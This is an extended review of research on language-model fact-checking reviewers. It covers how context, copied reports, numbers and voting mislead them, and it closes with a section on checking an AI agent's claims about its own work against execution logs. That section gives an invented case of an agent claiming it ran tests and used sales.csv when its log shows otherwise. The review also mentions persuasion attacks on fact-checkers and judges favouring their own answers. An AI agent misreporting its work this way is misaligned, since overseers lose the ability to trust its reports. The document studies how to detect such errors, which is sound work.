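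Eight of the ten models made the Labor Day error at least once, giving a verdict that contradicted all of their own confident judgements on the passages. The rules overturned 27 such verdicts, and in 19 of these cases the passage judgements pointed to the right label. Four of those 19 verdicts came from the 122-billion-parameter model.

The effect of the rules ranged from four more correct labels to 15 fewer, depending on the model. The model that lost 15 often answered "supported" while also reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim. A developer who changes the model should therefore retest the rules, even if they worked well before.

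These results show that a larger model won't necessarily remove the errors. The comparison didn't include the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't show how common the errors are in them. It also used an earlier prompt without the rule about reported statements. Nobody checked whether the passages contained all the evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

The findings on search are less likely to apply to stronger models, because only the 9-billion-parameter model planned the searches. A stronger model would probably make fewer formatting errors and might write better follow-up questions. Pavlíček and colleagues also used the 293 claims while developing their program, so its accuracy on new claims could differ.

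### Finding the step to repair

To find where an error arose, a developer needs test claims with known evidence and a record of the passages shown to the reviewer, its verdict before any rules were applied, and the final label. If the evidence is missing from the passages, the developer can check whether the collection lacks it, the search missed it, or the program dropped it when choosing passages. If the evidence is there but the first verdict is wrong, the likely cause is the reviewer's instructions or the model. If the first verdict is right but the final label is wrong, the likely cause is the rules.

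When a reply contradicts itself, the program could ask the reviewer again instead of abstaining. It could also follow the judgements on the passages, though that would have given the wrong label in 8 of the 27 cases from the ten models. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable in a product that must show users a passage supporting every verdict. The rule about reported statements is the obvious one to change first in Pavlíček and colleagues' program, because it removed seven correct labels for every correct label it restored.

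## Which claims and evidence mislead reviewers?

Reviewers make more mistakes when they can see the answer a claim came from, when several outlets repeat one report, and when the label depends on a number. Seeing the answer mainly misleads small models, but even the strongest models tested did worse with long pages than with short passages and rejected about a fifth of true claims containing numbers.

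### The answer around a claim

Niwa and colleagues built a Japanese test set, JSFactCheckBench, that measures several of these effects on the same claims. The claims come from 170 answers to 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance is free. Six models labelled 1,738 of the 1,913 claims; the other 175 were opinions or other statements that nobody could check.

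Each model reviewed claims in twelve settings, one for each combination of three amounts of context and four evidence options. The context was the claim alone, the claim with its reference time, or the claim with its reference time, the question and the full answer. For evidence, the model received nothing, the passage the annotators had relied on, up to 6,000 characters from the same page, or short extracts from up to ten pages. This table gives macro-F1 scores for four of the settings, all with the reference time.

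| Model | Passage, no answer | Passage and answer | Several pages, no answer | Several pages and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Japanese | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

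The first four are open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. With the right passage, their scores fell by about half when they were also given the question and answer. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of the claims "supported" without the answer and 93% with it. Only 53% were supported, so with the answer it must have wrongly accepted at least 39% of all the claims.

Scores probably dropped because the answer itself contains the claim, often in nearly the same words. A model that looks for matching text will find it there even if the web passage contradicts it. Niwa and colleagues also think that the open models treated the answer as evidence, even though the prompt instructed them not to. The extra length probably doesn't explain the drop, because replacing the short passage with a long stretch of the page lowered scores by no more than 0.12.

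Showing a reviewer the sentence that a claim came from can restore missing context, but showing it the whole answer risks misleading it. Developers can test for this by having the reviewer check the same claims with and without the whole answer and comparing the share it labels verified.

### Long pages, direct answers and dates

The six models scored within 0.08 of each other when they received only the claim and the annotators' passage. The gap between the best and the worst grew to 0.25 when the models had to find the passage among several pages. A developer who tested only with short passages might therefore choose the cheapest model and find it less reliable than expected on search results.

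Part of the loss came from reading more text. Giving the models one long page instead of the passage lowered every model's score, including GPT-5.1's by 0.07 and Sonnet 5's by 0.04. When the text came from several pages, only the open models clearly lost more, another 0.05 to 0.11. The total amount of text was similar, so the mixture of sources probably caused this further loss.

All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims. For the ambulance question, "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee" is a direct answer, while a claim about hospital charges is supplementary. When the evidence was one long page, accuracy was 4 to 12 percentage points lower on direct answers. The difference was statistically clear for three models, including Sonnet 5, which scored 67% on direct answers and 77% on supplementary claims.

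Direct answers and supplementary claims have almost the same mix of labels, so the mix can't explain the difference in accuracy. Perhaps direct answers are harder because the questions came from misleading posts, so a direct answer addresses the disputed point itself. Supplementary claims are about two and a half times as common, so they largely determine the overall score. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy of the six but did worse than GPT-5.1 on direct answers, which readers probably care about most.

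Stating the reference time helped only some models. It raised Llama-3.1-Swallow's score from 0.46 to 0.52 with several pages, but lowered Qwen3-Swallow's from 0.70 to 0.67 with the short passage. LLM-jp-4, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear change in any setting. About half of the questions have answers that don't change over time, so a benefit on the rest might not show in these scores.

### Copies of one report

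Several reports of a claim may all come from one source. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies in a labelled sample were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces.

Copies add little evidence because an outlet that reprints a story usually hasn't checked it. Suppose a reporter who investigates a claim is three times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. If three reporters investigate separately and all publish the claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If one reporter investigates and publishes it, and two other papers would reprint the story whether or not it was true, the odds only triple.

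To test whether reviewers allow for this, Metales and colleagues asked four models whether claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", were true. The models couldn't have learned about these people in training, so they had to rely on one to ten short reports from invented outlets. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 claims that the researchers had designated false.

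| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
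| Three identical reports and a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted most of the claims when shown three reprints of a report. Repetition affected Llama 3.2 only when the copies carried different outlet names, but it affected phi4 even when they all came from one outlet. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and the reason is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted most claims after a single report, so repetition could have little further effect.

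Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports differed in wording. Different wording is weak evidence that reports are independent, because anyone can have a language model reword an article.

The models accepted the invented world's true claims about as often as its false ones, as expected, since they had only the reports to go on. The sensible answer was therefore "unsure", but the main test didn't allow it. When Metales and colleagues added that option, phi4 chose it for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% after one report, 41% after three copies and none after three differently worded reports. The copies therefore moved models from "unsure" to "true" even when they weren't forced to choose between true and false.

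These results concern reviewers that must decide whether a claim is true. A reviewer that must decide only whether the reports support the claim would be right to answer "verified" after a single report.

Gemini 2.5 Pro used information about the reports' origins most consistently. It accepted none of the false claims when it saw a note that the reports were reprints of one story, and only 1% when a table listed the same original source for each. However, it also rejected all the true claims about invented people when it saw the note. Three reprints provide as much evidence as one report, and it had accepted 64% of the claims after one report, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning. When it could answer "unsure", it always did.

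The other models used this information less reliably. The table of sources lowered acceptance to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama 3.2, but neither the table nor the note affected phi4's acceptance. A false note that the copies were independent didn't clearly raise any model's acceptance.

A developer can also remove copies before the reviewer sees them. Metales and colleagues tried this with invented claims inserted into real news articles. When a language model had reworded the copies, showing phi4 only one report from each detected group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from 67% to 14%. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, the share of false claims accepted fell from 62% to 9%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell by 10 points.

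Ordinary text matching found none of the reworded copies. The method that worked checked whether a later article added any new names, numbers or quotations. But it recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details. It also can't detect sources that agree to publish the same falsehood without copying each other.

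### Authority and persuasive wording

A source's apparent authority can also sway models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Most models preferred facts from government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. Preferring an official register to an anonymous account is often reasonable, but the reversal is more worrying because repeating a claim takes almost no effort.

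Results on source prestige are mixed when the sources don't conflict. Attributing the reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News didn't make any of the four models in the duplicated-news study more likely to accept a claim. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that more prestigious sources moved four models slightly towards clearly false claims, but had varying effects on exaggerated ones.

Newer models may be less sensitive to claims of expertise. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models a question, the evidence, their earlier answer and an opposing argument from another assistant. Describing that assistant as a specialist made three older commercial models change their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the increase averaged 2 points and wasn't statistically significant for any single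 model. The study tested a specialist label on an assistant that disagreed with the model, so putting an expert's name on a piece of evidence could have a different effect.

Persuasive wording in a claim can also lower small reviewers' accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, even when they have the right evidence. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found this in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), but they didn't test the strongest models or persuasive wording in the evidence.

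### Numbers and rounding

A claim with one wrong number can match its evidence in every other word. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) took true claims from fact-checking sites and made them false by changing their numbers. Models then had to label each claim true or false, given the correct evidence. Most of the examples in this table come from the earlier *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), which used the same kinds of changes.

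| Change to a true claim | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different number, written another way | "3.5%" becomes "six percent" | 86% | 86% |
| Wrong approximate number | "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1200 dollars" | 93% | 92% |
| Range that excludes the right number | "25 percent" becomes "between 30 and 40 percent" | 93% | 92% |
| Random number of the same length | "100,000" becomes "423,823" | 90% | 92% |
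| Minus sign added | "4%" becomes "-4%" | 39% | 54% |
| Digits hidden | "100,000" becomes "#######" | 17% | 20% |

Both models averaged 74%, which understates how well they compared numbers. A claim with hidden digits isn't clearly false, and "unverified" would be a better label if the scheme included it. Without those claims, GPT-5.4 Pro's average would be about 87%. Readers might also take "fell by -4%" as a clumsy way of writing "fell by 4%". GPT-5.4 Pro still missed 7% to 14% of the more ordinary wrong numbers.

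These models more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting true claims. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted only 78% of the unaltered true claims, while it rejected 95% of the false ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 75% and 91%. Some rejections of true claims may be fair, because Aarnes and Setty had removed the fact-checkers' summaries and the models had no option to label the remaining evidence insufficient.

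Some models are more likely than others to reject a true claim after its number is correctly rounded or replaced with a range. In *NumPert*, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning accepted 83% of true claims in their original form, 61% after correct rounding and 44% with a range containing the right number. GPT-5 accepted 76%, 75% and 73%. A model that requires an exact match will reject "about 1,000 dollars" when the figure in the evidence is 1,025.

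Training can fix one numerical weakness and create another. Aarnes and Setty trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on altered claims, after which it caught 97.7% of the false ones. But it also judged that "$24.9 million" supported a claim that a film had grossed "more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which doesn't work when a claim sets a minimum.

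On pairs of Wikipedia sentences in which only a number in the evidence differed, the trained model got both halves right for 54% of the pairs, compared with 84% before training. Training on altered claims and altered evidence together raised that figure to 97% without lowering accuracy on the altered claims.

### Several steps of reasoning

Many tests contain few claims that take more than one step to check, so a reviewer can score high even if it handles such claims badly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, examined LLM-AggreFact, a widely used benchmark that combines nine datasets. They had GPT-4o mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 examples, kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdicts matched the benchmark's labels, and sorted these by type of reasoning.

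Most of the explanations involved only finding a passage that stated, paraphrased or contradicted the claim. Step-by-step checks appeared in at most about 0.9% of examples in any of the nine collections. But about half of the examples in one collection of news summaries required combining several pieces of information, so difficulty varies across the benchmark. The analysis may also understate the difficulty, because it excluded every example on which GPT-4o mini disagreed with the label, and those probably included many of the hardest.

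Matching words can fail when a claim and its evidence use different units. In one example, the claim was that water boils at 100°C, and the document gave the boiling point as 212°F. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model, rejected the claim, although the two temperatures are the same. A 1-billion-parameter reviewer that Rao and Callison-Burch had trained to explain its reasoning accepted the claim, but its explanation included the false statement that 100°C was equivalent to 100°F.

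The small reviewer's mistakes varied by subject. On LLM-AggreFact, its most common mistake was accepting claims only because they shared words with the document. On scientific claims, 41% of its errors came from demanding explicit support for every detail, and another 33% came from confusion about negation or time. On claims based on school mathematics problems, 43% of its errors were in arithmetic. Stronger models may show a very different pattern of errors, so these results are mainly useful as a list of errors to test for.

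### Negation and absence

Even recent models can overlook the word "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to questions and their negated versions. The models gave the same answer to both in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The test involved answering questions, so reviewers may make this mistake less often when comparing a claim with a passage.

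Claims that something didn't happen are also hard to check, because few pages report non-events. One claim in JSFactCheckBench was that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. Annotators were instructed to label such a claim "supported" if none of the candidate pages mentioned the event, but the models were instructed to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was insufficient. A cautious AI reviewer could therefore follow its instructions and still be marked wrong.

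### Recent and local events

Yao and colleagues' study of AI-written news shows that models know less about local events than about national ones. The study also included stories by a second model, GLM-4, which brought the total to 1,337 claims. One local claim was that a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, would take place at Arsenal Park, while a claim in the national or international category gave the date of the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony.

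Without searching, GPT-4o failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 39% of the national claims in its own stories and 80% of the local ones. For GLM-4's stories the figures were 31% and 75%. Both models also did better on stable facts, such as a tennis player's nationality, than on events, such as where a final took place. Yao and colleagues suggest that training data covers well-known and stable facts more thoroughly.

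In most of these failures the model gave no verdict, which is often the right response to a claim about an obscure event when it has no evidence. Newer models know about more recent events, but any model's training data ends at some date and leaves out much local news. A search can supply the missing information only if someone has published a page about the event.

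## Do larger models or several reviewers give better labels?

Larger models and groups of reviewers sometimes give better labels, but the gains are often small. In the most direct comparison, a small model labelled more claims correctly than a model three times its size, and a majority vote over five readings added only 3 percentage points. Votes add little because reviewers often make the same mistakes.

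### Size, votes and roles on the same evidence

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave every reviewer the same evidence, so the results don't depend on search. They used 300 AVeriTeC claims. Annotators had marked 105 as supported, 105 as refuted, 45 as lacking evidence and 45 as conflicting. For each claim, the researchers mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims on related topics, usually for a total of eight passages.

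Four open models labelled each claim once: Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters (9B), a 27B version of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 30B. The 9B model also read each claim five times with the passages in different orders, and the majority label counted. The most elaborate method, called a Tribunal, divides the work into roles:

1. An advocate looks for the strongest case for or against the claim and quotes the passages behind it.
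2. A challenger reads the same passages without seeing the advocate's reply. It looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications, again with quotations.
3. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the passage it cites.
4. An auditor reads the remaining quotations without knowing which role proposed them or what they are meant to show. It decides whether they show that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither.
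5. The program accepts a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes some further rules, such as a check on the dates of numbers.
6. The program derives the label. The claim is verified if accepted findings only support it, contradicted if they only refute it, and conflicting if there are unresolved findings on both sides. With no accepted finding, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "unverified".

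A final role writes an explanation but can't change the label.

| Method | Correct labels, of 300 | Claims given a label other than "unverified" | Share of those labels correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, one reading | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen 27B, one reading | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Gemma 31B, one reading | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
| Nemotron 30B, one reading | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 |
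| Qwen 9B, vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 |

Across six combinations of models, the Tribunal alone gave between 153 and 164 correct labels. It did worse than a single reading mainly because it abstained. With the 9B model in every role, it reached a verdict on 166 claims and was right on 130, while a single reading was right on 121 of the same claims. It abstained on another 132 claims, and was right on 34 of these, while the single reading was right on 63. It also almost never returned "conflicting", so it had little chance of correctly labelling the 45 claims for which that was the right answer.

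Some abstentions were avoidable. For example, all six versions of the Tribunal abstained on the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, although the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In the all-27B version, the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a period.

The Tribunal worked better when it was used to correct the 9B model's labels. Its verdicts replaced those labels except where it abstained, which fixed 16 labels and made seven correct ones wrong. This left 195 labels correct and used about 21,000 tokens per claim, both close to the figures for the vote. The gains from the Tribunal and the vote are modest compared with the effect of passage order, since the single reading and the vote differed in correctness on 8% of the claims. In an earlier trial with retrieved web pages, a vote over eight readings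 was right on 48 of 100 claims and a single reading on 50.

### Why the larger model scored lower

The 27B model labelled 30 fewer claims correctly than the 9B model, and nearly all of the difference came from supported claims. It labelled 44 of the 105 supported claims correctly, compared with 72 for the 9B model. It also answered "not enough information" more often, for 151 claims compared with 93.

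One claim was that two named men had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the incident and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model labeled the claim as verified and treated the missing names as a minor gap. The 27B and Gemma models labeled it "not enough information".

The larger models were arguably right, because the prompt allowed "supported" only if the passages established the whole claim. These models applied that instruction more strictly than the annotators applied their own standard. Pavlíček and colleagues also developed the prompt with the 9B model, used compressed versions of all four models, and switched off written reasoning. The result shows that a larger model can score lower, but it doesn't show that the model understands evidence less well.

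Size helped with refuted claims in another comparison. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama 3.1 models on AVeriTeC claims with retrieved evidence. The 70B model had an F1 of 0.82 on refuted claims, and the 8B model had 0.65. They scored almost the same on supported claims, and the 70B model scored zero on claims with conflicting evidence.

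A stronger model can also make different errors without scoring much higher. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns only a label and a probability. On 495 claims with two possible labels, Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, although Astra cost 187 times as much. Astra wrongly verified fewer of the unsupported claims than Jev (14% compared with 23%), but the published totals imply that it wrongly rejected more of the supported ones (27% compared with 18%). Giving Astra more reasoning effort changed its score by only 0.3 points.

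Whether the extra cost is worthwhile therefore depends on which error matters more. GPT-6 Astra would suit a product that must not approve unsupported claims. No published comparison of model size, number of votes and reviewer roles on fixed evidence appears to include models as strong as Astra or Claude Fable 5.

### The auditor shapes the result

The Tribunal's verdicts were correct 77% to 81% of the time, whichever models filled its roles. Pavlíček and colleagues found no support for their expectations that a larger auditor would make the verdicts more reliable or that an auditor from another model family would share fewer errors with the reviewer.

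The auditor strongly affected which claims received a verdict. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models proposed the findings. Two with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes did so on 72% to 75%. A 9B auditor accepted 106 supporting findings from the 9B proposers, and a 27B auditor accepted 68 from the same proposers. The 27B model was thus as strict when auditing as when it worked alone.

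The biggest improvement came from pairing a strict model with a more lenient one. When an all-27B Tribunal corrected the 27B model's labels, correct labels rose from 156 to 176. With a 9B auditor, they rose to 186. But the 9B model had already reached 186 in a single reading, so the developer could have had the same score with much less computation.

### Verdicts without the evidence

In a further test, Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotators' evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The correct label was nearly always "unverified", but the reviewers still labeled 7% to 14% of the claims "verified" or "contradicted".

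| Method | Claims given a verdict, of 300 | Verdicts that matched the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B, one reading | 43 | 27 |
| Qwen 27B, one reading | 21 | 17 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 38 | 28 |
| Tribunal, 9B proposers and 27B auditor | 25 | 19 |

Most of the verdicts were "correct", possibly because the models had learned some of them in training, since AVeriTeC and the fact-checks behind it are public. A model that has memorized a verdict can return the right label whatever the passages contain. That label is still a mistake for a reviewer that must judge only the evidence, and memorized verdicts won't help with new claims. Other correct verdicts may be lucky guesses, or rest on a passage that happened to be relevant.

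Others were based on passages unrelated to the claim. The all-9B Tribunal marked "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals" as refuted after reading about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the program's check.

Stronger models can score well without evidence too. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims. It labelled 51 correctly from the claim alone and 55 with the annotators' evidence, so a high score with evidence is a poor measure of how well it used that evidence. Memory may explain much of its score without evidence, though clues in the wording and the large share of refuted claims could also have helped. With passages from a simple search instead, the model labelled only 24 correctly, or 30 when it could request a second search.

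Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that Llama 3.1, an older model, also reached a verdict on about half of the claims when it had no evidence. A developer can test a model for this by withholding the evidence, preferably with claims that are newer than the model.

### Why votes can't remove shared mistakes

Suppose three reviewers choose between two labels and each is right on 80% of claims. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

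0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three reviewers are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6%. If all three are wrong on the same claims, accuracy stays at 80%. If exactly two reviewers share each mistake, the majority is wrong on 30% of claims, so accuracy falls to 70%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real reviewers are from independence. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the majority of 100 human annotators supplied each reference label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

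effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 9 reviewers and a correlation r of 0.39, the effective number of independent reviewers is about 2.2. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On a second collection, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points, though a developer would need human labels to identify that member. On 51 pairs, all nine models were wrong, and about half of these mistakes came from overusing "contradiction". Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

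Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent votes. The models were also mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Combining correlated reviewers can still improve accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations to label shopping data. They were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best model, scoring 84.3% on legal questions against 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

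### Does mixing model families help?

Models from different families share somewhat fewer errors, but the difference may be too small to matter. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open models that judged statements true or false. It used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations.

| Study | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
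|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In the last study, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues explain why with a formula for the share of false claims that both reviewers accept:

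shared false acceptances = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each reviewer accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. If each reviewer accepts 10% of false claims and r is 0.36, both accept the same false claim in 4.2% of cases. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, as does keeping r at 0.36 and lowering each reviewer's error rate to 8%. A second reviewer from another company is therefore a poor choice if it is noticeably less accurate.

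Models from different families can also make similar errors. In the fixed-evidence study, the 27B Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong label on 115 of them. The two Qwen models had less similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which suggests that shared errors may persist as models improve. GPT-6 Astra and Jev are very different products, yet they were both wrong on 66 of Do Rosario and Atef's claims, about three times as many as if their errors were independent. The human labels may be wrong on some of these claims.

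Developers can detect some shared errors without human labels by asking reviewers about a claim and its opposite. For example, two reviewers share a mistake if both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that it is more than 72. But if both accept only the false statement, this check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

### Do reviewers favour their own family's text?

Current models tend to rate their own answers more highly than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 positions. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect.

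This needn't mean that a model recognises and favours its own work. The error that leads a model to write that an unsafe drug is safe may also lead it to approve that sentence later. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a related explanation on older models. When a judge had answered a question badly, they compared its preference for its own answer with its preference for another model's equally bad answer. The judges' difficulty with such questions explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

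Evidence is mixed on whether AI reviewers favor answers from their own model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models checking solutions to problems were more likely to accept wrong ones from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with three recent models as judges, found no strong pattern of this kind.

None of these studies had reviewers label single claims against supplied evidence, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. It could be smaller, because the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory alone. When a reviewer does work from memory, using the model that wrote the claim is a clear risk whatever causes the effect, because the model may repeat its original mistake.

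### Does confidence identify wrong labels?

A reviewer's stated confidence is usually a weak guide to whether its label is correct. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking platform, asked five leading models with web search, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge 1,000 recent claims on a five-point scale. The models gave 76% of their answers a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10, yet all five agreed on only 37% of the claims. On 23% of the claims, at least two verdicts were two or more steps apart, such as "true" and "mixed". The models agreed more often when all five reported high confidence. The study had no human labels, so it can't show how often the confident answers were wrong.

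Small models' stated confidence is a particularly poor guide to whether they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that typical stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 as model size increased. The larger models' confidence was more accurate only because they were right more often.

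A probability that a model calculates for its label can be more useful than a confidence number it writes. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong label from Jev, the correct one has the higher probability about 72% of the time. Keeping only the most confident 35% of labels raised the precision of "verified" from 84% to 97%, but left the other 65% of claims without a label. When Do Rosario and Atef also sent Jev's less confident labels to Astra, they matched Astra's balanced accuracy at a third of the cost, but sending the same share of claims at random had the same result. Astra's provider doesn't expose such probabilities, so developers can't run the same test on Astra.

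Training may make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to report its confidence on factual questions cut the share of wrong answers given with high confidence from 88.5% to 3.2%. Prompting the model to evaluate itself cut it only to 39.7%. For fact-checking, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning. On three collections, this combined measure matched accuracy better than stated confidence did.

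Disagreement between reviewers is another sign that a label may be wrong. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the pairs where all nine models agreed and 63% of those where at least one dissented. A developer could send the disputed claims to people first, but should also have them check a sample of the unanimous ones, because 9% of the unanimous labels were wrong.

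## Can a reviewer check what an AI agent says it did?

A reviewer can check many of an AI agent's claims about its own work by comparing them with the execution record, a log of the agent's commands, tool calls, files and results. In tests from late 2026, one such reviewer caught 97% of planted faults, and another wrongly approved 5% to 14% of failed tasks. But the record covers only what happened during the work, so for some claims the reviewer must also inspect the finished files or run the code again.

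Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a sales program and plot the monthly totals (the example is invented). The agent reports:

> I fixed the bug and ran the tests. All tests pass. The figure comes from sales.csv.

According to the record, the agent edited the program, ran a script that loaded sales_old.csv, and saved the figure. The record contains no test run.

### Complete and incomplete records

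The right labels depend on whether the record could be missing something.

| Claim | If the record is complete | If the record may have gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests. | Contradicted | Unverified |
| All tests pass. | Unverified | Unverified |
| The figure comes from sales.csv. | Contradicted | Unverified |

If a complete log shows no test run, the agent didn't run the tests. If the log may be missing some commands, the agent might have run them. In both cases, the claim "All tests pass" is unverified rather than contradicted, because the tests might pass even if nobody has run them.

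The agent could also have redrawn the figure from the right file later, in a step missing from the log. The reviewer could rule this out if the log stored a digest of each figure, a short code computed from the file's contents. If the figure drawn from sales_old.csv had the same digest as the delivered figure, "contradicted" would be the right label despite the gaps in the log.

A recorded test run verifies the claim "I ran the tests", but it doesn't always verify "all tests pass". If the agent edited the program after the tests passed, the second claim is unverified for the code it delivered.

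Damaged records can mislead reviewers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a task that required version 1.36.8 of a software package. The agent had checked the version, but the log showed a directory listing where the result should have been. A reviewer using GPT-5.6 Luna found no line with the version number and labelled the requirement refuted. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, the reviewer recognised that a missing line didn't mean the version was wrong, and it verified the requirement from other entries in the log.

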